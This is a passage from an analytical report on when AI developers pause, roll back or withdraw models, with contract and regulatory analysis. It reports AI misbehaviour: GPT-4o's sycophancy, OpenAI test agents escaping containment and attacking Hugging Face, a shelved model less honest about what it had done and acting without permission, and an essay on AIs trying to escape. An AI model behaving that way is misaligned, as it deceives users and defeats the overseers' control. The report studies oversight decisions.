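The organizations that lost Claude or ChatGPT were customers. A developer that withdraws its own model gives up revenue, but it knows from its records how many people still use the model. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the developers' announcements.

### Three decisions about GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025 an update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

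OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was quick for a product that 500 million people used each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and those users lost only an update that was a few days old.

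Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. So some of what the company measured as the update's benefit, b in the threshold rule, was its harmful tendency to agree with users.

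OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The removal was unrelated to misbehaviour. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model to paying customers. It returned within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and after some days according to Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*.

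Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. In about 13%, users described relying on the model for work, and in about 27%, they expressed attachment to it as a companion. Posts in which users complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the findings apply more to the campaigners than to ChatGPT's users in general.

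OpenAI had a safety reason not to bring GPT-4o back. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. From late August, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. Many of the users who relied on the model emotionally were probably among those who most wanted it back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. Emotional reliance cannot fully explain the protest, since some users had built their work around the model and had received no notice.

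OpenAI then limited the riskiest use instead of removing the model. By late September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Campaigners objected to this switching too. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, but it stayed in ChatGPT for three more months.

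On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had the warmth and creativity users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits or any harm in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety played a part in the decision.

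Business customers could still use GPT-4o inside their own customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software firms could still use an older, unchanging version through the API, which lets other companies' programs call a model.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. People posted more around the final retirement in February than they had in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In the six months between, it had adjusted its newer models in response to complaints, most users had moved, and it had given two weeks' notice. The volume of protest was a poor guide to whether the company would back down, perhaps because by February it had much less to lose by refusing.

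### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and moved to shut the activity down, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes two pauses. The company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of run resume once it met new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn dates the reinforcement learning pause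 to late July.

A second trigger came on the evening of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded after several days of tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" capability for cyberattacks in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its written policy had committed it to pause at that level, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But in its statement of 18 August, OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

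TechSpot suggested another motive, asking how far a threat Senator Bernie Sanders made on 10 August had influenced the slowdown. If Kahn's dates are right, training had stopped about two weeks before the threat, so it could at most have influenced what OpenAI announced on 18 August. OpenAI did not reply when reporters asked when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

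Much of OpenAI's work continued. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many smaller jobs were still on hold, but it was training and testing at a smaller scale to gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models involved in the July attack and implies that it was already on general release. OpenAI did not say in its August statements on the pauses that it was withdrawing Sol from customers, so it paused some of its research but left its product on sale. That may have been reasonable, because a model answering customers' requests can have much less freedom than agents in a research cluster.

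OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research but doesn't say how much money they cost. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Most of the organizations described so far kept their systems running when they were in doubt. The low threshold for a pause is sensible because pausing a single training run causes little disruption. Nobody outside the company has reported how often the teams use the rule.

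Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the partial pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. When a company promises a release before finishing the safety work, outsiders have reason to suspect that the results can delay the release but not prevent it.

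On 20 September an agent in testing again gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it had paused the training of its most advanced models for a second time. Micah Carroll, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company had also stopped running its most capable models entirely until it had hardened its systems. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and on completing further red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's defences.

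OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It announced the restart on 23 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes the restart as covering reinforcement learning and internal use, which suggests that customers kept their access during the pause.

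In August, OpenAI added controls to separate riskier work from the internet, but these safeguards lasted about a month after it announced them. Waymo similarly returned its cars to the freeway after each correction, and the incidents recurred. In October, OpenAI took the stricter step of barring internet access altogether when training its most advanced models. Removing internet access is easier to check than guarding it, but the company gave up whatever its models had gained from using the internet in training.

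### A shelved model and a delay without an incident

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been days or weeks away. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

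OpenAI did not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, although the sunk-cost experiments suggest that the temptation to do so would have been strong. The company had already spent the money and nearly finished the product, like the airline whose aircraft was 90% complete. The model was also better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

OpenAI did have an easy alternative. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers lost nothing they already had, and OpenAI could use much of what it had learned in its next model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A developer that shelves a release can also still use the model internally.

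After the flattering update of 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had used its deception tests mostly to track general progress, not to block launches. It promised to treat deception and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when users liked the model. Seventeen months later, deception was one of the two faults that blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. The promise may have led to that decision, or the company may have become more cautious after a summer of bad publicity.

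Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but disliked that it was voluntary. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it strange that anyone would debate withholding it. He added that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI applied a strict standard or only withheld a plainly defective product.

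On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had postponed pretraining its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

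The delay shows that a developer can stop before anything has gone wrong, but it may not achieve much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay also did not follow from a standing promise. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

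### Grok and WizardLM-2

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has kept its model Grok running through repeated scandals. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies to users of the social network X. By xAI's account, the change that caused this had been live for about 16 hours when the company switched off Grok's replies there. It restored them within days, and it launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the scandal. In that case xAI acted about as fast as OpenAI had with the flattering update.

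xAI was slower to act the following winter. From late December 2025, users of X used Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images but did not forbid the images themselves. Musk accused the British government, which had threatened action, of looking for an excuse for censorship.

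Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reporters who tested Grok in early February could still sometimes get sexualized images.

Dependence cannot explain this delay. Image editing was a separate feature, few businesses relied on it, and users had many other tools for harmless editing. The evidence was also clear, since anyone could see the pictures on X. Google had faced a milder problem in February 2024, when its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Within days of the complaints, it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and it began restoring the feature six months later. The two companies seem to have wanted different things. Users had asked for the undressed images.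 A company that gains attention from a feature and regards its critics as censors may count part of the harm as a benefit, like the landlords and welfare agencies in the study of 40 campaigns.

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took them down within about a day. The team explained that it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which the company required before any release. Microsoft gave up almost nothing by withdrawing the models, but other people had already downloaded the weights and posted copies, so the models remained easy to find.

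### Do developers stop only what is cheap to stop?

One reading of this record is that developers stop when the evidence is clear. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the day it recognized the model's flattery, paused research soon after the July attack, and gave up a nearly finished model because of poor test results.

A less flattering reading is that developers stop what is cheap to stop:

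| Decision | What customers lost | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures of people paused, 2024 | One feature for six months | Other image generators |
| GPT-4o update rolled back, 2025 | An update a few days old | The previous version |
| GPT-4o retired, 2026 | An old model that few still chose | Newer models |
| OpenAI's two training pauses, 2026 | Nothing immediately | Models already on sale |
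| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 2026 | A model they had never had | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | Nothing immediately | Models already on sale |

No developer in these cases withdrew its main model while customers depended on it and had no close substitute. The closest case was in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o but reversed the decision within days, even though it could offer GPT-5 instead.

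The second reading fits the table better, but "cheap" needs qualifying. OpenAI's pauses had little effect on its customers, but they held its researchers back considerably while rivals were still training. According to ABC News, Altman said the company would act unilaterally until the industry agreed on common standards. A developer that cared only about its lead would have considered even a two-week pause a significant loss.

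It is also not a fault in itself to stop first where little would be lost, since the threshold rule requires less evidence in those cases. Both readings fit most of this record. They would differ on a model that had a proven and serious fault but that customers could not easily replace. Grok's image editing fits neither reading well, because the evidence was strong and little would have been lost by stopping, yet xAI still hesitated.

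In a 2024 essay, "Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?", AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that a company whose AI does most of its research might well keep using it even after catching it trying to escape. He reasoned that the company's staff could dispute what the incident meant, the model would be extremely valuable, and competitors would carry on.

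OpenAI's conduct in 2026 only partly fits Shlegeris's pessimistic view. After its agents acted without authorization, OpenAI stopped training twice, disclosed that it had done so and accepted delays, which is more than many of his readers would have expected. Yet both pauses were short, and the conditions for ending the second concerned containment. OpenAI had to show that agents could no longer get out by the same route, but neither of its two published conditions required it to show that they would no longer try. In August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment first, but only for its largest planned run. Running a model under tighter safeguards after it has misbehaved is close to what Shlegeris expected. It can also be a defensible policy, and his own organization studies how to do it safely. Whether it was defensible here depends on how good the safeguards were, and the first ones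 failed within weeks.

Pausing was also easier for OpenAI than for the company he imagined, which could barely work without the model. OpenAI could keep selling its products and run smaller experiments while it repaired its systems. As AI does more of the developers' own research, a pause will disrupt their work more, and their conduct in 2026 will become a weaker guide to what they would do.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. OpenAI announced its first training pause only after the two-week pause had ended, and it announced the end of its second about three weeks late. In September, an independent research firm, Transluce AI, said it had found signs of another attempted attack by an OpenAI agent. OpenAI had not responded when Kahn wrote about it. Developers may also have shelved other models without announcing it, which would make them look less cautious than they are. They may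 also have kept a model they knew was faulty without disclosing the fault.

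## What contracts, laws and company policies allow

Developers mostly decide in private whether to withdraw a model, but they publish their terms of supply. Those terms and a few laws determine who may stop a system, how much warning everyone else gets and who bears the loss.

### What suppliers' standard terms provide

Suppliers revise their terms often, and large customers negotiate their own. The examples here come from standard terms and documentation published in 2025.

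A customer who pays per request can leave easily. Anthropic's commercial terms let either side end the agreement for convenience (without giving a reason), though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Either side can also end it for cause if the other commits a serious breach. The right to end for cause is of limited use against a misbehaving model, because suppliers usually offer their models "as is" and warn that outputs may be wrong. A hospital, for example, would struggle to show that a made-up blood pressure reading in a model's output broke the contract.

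The developer can suspend service much faster. OpenAI's business terms let it cut off a customer immediately to prevent a security risk or another credible risk of harm. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension and accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes.

Providers give more warning before planned retirements. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service that offers models from several developers, gives at least six months. Google's general cloud terms require it to give 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. The Pentagon took just over seven months to replace Claude, so 60 days would be very little time for an organization that has built a model into many of its systems.

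Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer can refuse automatic upgrades to an OpenAI model, but the service stops working when Microsoft retires the version in use. Staying on a fixed version protects the customer from a bad update, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it also leaves the customer with faults that the developer has corrected in a newer version.

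Standard contract terms do little to help customers switch to another model. Amazon's cloud agreement gives departing customers 30 days to retrieve their data, but it does not require Amazon to rewrite their prompts for the new model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman et al., 2025) points out that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to move. Coding agents may reduce that cost by writing the replacement software. But *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites common estimates that running, maintaining and eventually retiring software makes up 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost, so cheaper programming affects only the remaining 20% to 40%.

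Suppliers also limit what they pay when something goes wrong. A typical clause excludes lost profits and caps liability at the fees from the previous 12 months. If the hospital pays €200,000 a year and an interruption costs it €2 million, it can recover at most a tenth of its loss. The cap usually covers losses from a faulty model too, so a supplier that keeps the model running also bears little of its customer's loss. Injured patients may still be able to sue, because they have not signed the contract.

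### Stopping in month 6 of 36

Customers often get lower prices or guaranteed capacity by committing to a minimum payment. Bedrock customers who reserve capacity for one or six months cannot cancel it early, and large companies sign commitments that last for years.

Suppose the insurer from the threshold calculation has agreed to pay at least $1 million a month for 36 months. At the end of month 6, its staff report that the system may be rejecting valid claims. The insurer has paid $6 million and owes another $30 million. Before fees, the system is worth $2 million a month more than human claims handlers. A real fault would cost $10 million a month, and switching would cost $6 million. The insurer considers costs and benefits over the remaining 30 months.

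If the insurer has no way out of the contract, the $30 million is a sunk cost, but the commitment still affects the decision because it makes further use free. Under a pay-per-use contract, withdrawing the system would give up $2 million a month in benefits but save the $1 million monthly fee, for a net loss of $1 million a month. Under the commitment, withdrawal saves no fees, so the insurer loses the full $2 million a month.

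| Contract | Monthly benefit given up (b) | Cost of stopping used in the decision (S) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per use | $1m | $6m | 12% |
| Exit fee of half the remaining payments | $1m | $21m | 17% |
| All remaining payments due regardless | $2m | $6m | 22% |
| Same, but the manager adds the $30m to the cost of stopping | $2m | $36m | 32% |

The manager in the last row counts the commitment twice, first by treating further use as free and then by treating the payments as a loss caused by leaving.

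A right to terminate for cause would help the insurer only a little. If it could avoid the $30 million only by proving that the fault was real, its threshold would fall from 22% to 20%, because when a fault is unlikely, the insurer would probably have to pay anyway.

Payments become sunk when the customer loses its last chance to avoid them. Suppose the contract lets the insurer leave at month 12 or month 24 with two months' notice. In month 6, only the $6 million due by month 12 is sunk, and the insurer can still avoid the other $24 million. If it misses the deadline at the end of month 10, another $12 million becomes sunk. An insurer that finds a possible fault in month 8 should try to finish its investigation before that deadline, or give notice while still investigating.

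A spending commitment restricts the customer less if it is with a cloud provider that sells several models. If the insurer can spend its $1 million a month on another model it needs, the threshold for withdrawing the faulty one is again 12%.

### Uninterrupted service and the power to pull a model

A hospital that uses an AI triage model would like the developer to promise a year's notice before stopping it. The developer cannot safely promise this, because it may learn at any time that the model gives dangerous advice. Standard terms let the developer suspend the model and leave customers with most of the cost.

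A better contract could let the developer suspend a model immediately for listed safety reasons but require a year's notice for any other withdrawal. The developer could also keep an earlier version or a second model ready for critical customers, at extra cost.

The developer can also give the customer a copy of the model to run on its own computers. The customer then controls when the model stops, and the developer cannot suspend or correct it. The US military used Claude this way on its classified networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a court it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed. If Anthropic had discovered a dangerous fault in one, it could only have warned the Pentagon and offered a replacement.

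A customer that runs its own copy of an AI system can still depend on the vendor. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue that the military mostly rents its AI and has limited ability to control or oversee it. For example, taxpayers paid to develop the Maven platform, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They also note that the Pentagon's newer deals with AI companies appear to give it more say over how it uses their models. More say over use would not give the Pentagon the knowledge to repair a model that misbehaves.

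### Two rulings on Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led two courts to consider how much influence a developer has over a model it has supplied. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system, while Section 4713 applies to "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use.

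On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the government's designation of Anthropic under Section 3252 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had denied the company a fair process and had no adequate basis for the designation.

A four-page Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers must test any new version before it completely replaces the old one. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust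 Anthropic. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would perform as needed. It also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded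 Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

The two accounts of the technology are compatible, because a developer may determine through training what a model will refuse to do and still be unable to reach the model after delivery. It is less clear how serious the refusals were. In the California case, the government relied on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court saw no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied.

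Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to other companies. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic argues that companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

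Although neither case was about withdrawing a faulty model, a company that wants government contracts now has a reason to give up any right to interrupt service, including for safety. Section 4713 lists a product's maintenance and retirement among the stages that someone might manipulate. A developer that withdrew a model over the Pentagon's objections might be accused of such manipulation, although it would have a good defence if the contract allowed the withdrawal and specified when it could happen.

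The government also threatened to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude. Three days before the deadline for accepting the government's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. President Trump later threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, although its chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with a transition. An order under the Act could have obstructed Anthropic if it had wanted to withdraw Claude because of a fault.

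The appeals ruling may not last. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling does not settle the matter, because the Pentagon treats the two designations as separate actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

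Some contractors may stop using Claude in more of their work than the government requires. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said in the California case that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, or even as a general tool to write software for military systems. After the appeals ruling on the other designation, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

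### European rules on stopping and leaving

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest duties to withdraw AI, but its most important ones do not apply yet. Suppliers will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the Act. Organizations that use a high-risk system will have to suspend it, and tell the supplier and the authorities, if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so both duties would cover the invented hospital's software.

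These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws regulate. Until then, a hospital in Europe must rely mainly on its contract and on existing law, such as medical device rules.

National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that breaks the EU AI Act, normally within no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authorities can ban the system or withdraw it themselves. These powers are of limited use while the high-risk requirements are on hold, because few of the Act's rules currently apply to most systems.

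The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine developers that refuse. It does not appear to have used that power publicly yet. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in 2023 under privacy law, which regulators can still use.

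The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, helps customers leave cloud services, a category broad enough to include many hosted AI products. A provider may not require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days and keep the service running in the meantime, though it can take up to seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

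The Data Act would not have saved the insurer much of its $30 million. It bans charges for switching providers, but a fixed-term contract can still include a penalty for ending early. It also gives customers a right to their data but not to the developer's model, so they must still find and test a replacement.

Banks and insurers in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. For technology that supports a critical or important function, they must have an exit plan that lets them leave a supplier without disrupting their business. They must test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Their contracts must also require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. An AI system that decides insurance claims would probably fall under these rules.

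DORA also lets financial supervisors, as a last resort, require a bank to suspend its use of a critical technology supplier or end the contract if the supplier leaves serious risks unaddressed. In November 2025, European supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. When a bank uses a model through one of those clouds, supervisors may therefore oversee the cloud supplier but not the model's developer. There is no well-known case of supervisors using this power against an AI service.

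### American rules

No general federal law in the US lets a regulator order a company to withdraw an AI model. Regulators can act when the AI is part of something they already supervise, as the highway safety agency can with robotaxis.

The Federal Trade Commission has also obtained withdrawals through settlements under consumer-protection law. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the commission accused it of falsely flagging customers as shoplifters. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020, so the ban only prevented it from resuming.

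Federal agencies have stricter rules for their own AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing before use and continued monitoring, to AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, for example because stopping would seriously obstruct critical work. An agency that has not maintained its fallback could use such a waiver to keep a faulty system. The rules exclude national-security systems, so they do not apply to much of the work from which the Pentagon removed Claude.

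A companion memorandum tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier when they buy AI, partly by securing rights to their data and planning for a handover. Under an executive order of July 2025, the supplier must pay the cost of decommissioning if an agency ends a contract because a language model breaks the administration's rules on political neutrality and the supplier has had time to correct the problem. A similar clause could cover deception or unauthorized actions. Moving the cost of stopping to the supplier would lower S for the agency, although suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the risk.

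Federal agencies made their fastest known removals of AI under different authority. Some agencies blocked Claude within days of the president's order, and they did not have to find that it had failed a safeguard. Limits on an agency's legal power to stop using a system are evidently less of an obstacle when its leaders want to stop.

### Promises to pause

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. Some include a promise to stop:

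| Developer and year of the policy | What triggers the promise | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability | Halt development until it has safeguards for that level |
| Meta, 2025 | A model could enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Stop development |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce | Pause development and deployment |
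| xAI, 2025 | Keeping a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely | Shut it down temporarily |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Available safeguards may not be enough | Possibly put deployment or development on hold |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Delay development |

Most of these promises are about building or releasing a new model, and only Microsoft's and xAI's clearly extend to models already in use. The triggers are catastrophes or capabilities that could cause them. A model that invents blood pressure readings or undresses people in photographs would not trigger any of the promises, so xAI's promise did not bind the company during the Grok scandal.

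Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 such frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of their principles is that a developer should commit to pausing if it cannot get its safeguards to the required level. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from omitting things that a competitor already does.

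Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They were often unclear about who makes the final decision and who can veto it. Several measured risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry relax its standards. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Two months after the evaluation, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, as described earlier.

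Few companies had anyone independent to press for a pause. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated senior risk officer in detail.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring requires judgement and that the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A low-scoring company could still stop when it should. In 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra as its policy required, but it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that its "Critical" threshold does not cover.

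Some governments now require such frameworks. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for one. Zhang and colleagues find that developers in China must assess models before release and report incidents, but do not have to commit in advance to specific measures for dangerous capabilities.

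California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company that promised to pause at a defined threshold and then continued could be fined, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise only to consider pausing. The law could therefore encourage vague promises unless regulators also set minimum requirements for frameworks. The fine is also small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, so a developer that wanted to continue could afford to pay it.

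## Tests of measures that help organizations stop

A state can fine a developer for breaking its promise to pause, but somebody inside the company still has to order the pause. Researchers have tested several ways of helping people stop, mostly on banks with bad loans and on students and managers judging invented projects. They call the result de-escalation, which in *Cutting Your Losses* includes redirecting a project as well as abandoning it. This broader meaning suits AI systems, because turning off one feature is sometimes enough.

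### Limits set in advance

*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarizes the first comparison of techniques for reducing escalation, which Simonson and Staw published in 1992. Simonson and Staw tried six instructions on people whose earlier investment had done badly. Three reduced further spending: asking people to name minimum results below which they would change course, easing their worries about justifying themselves, and telling them that others would judge how they made the decision. Telling people that others would judge them by the results of their first investment increased spending. Asking them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not help.

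The findings on accountability look doubtful. Other researchers repeated that part of the experiment twice, the second time with a stronger instruction and more participants. Neither kind of accountability had any effect in either repeat. They did not retest the minimum targets.

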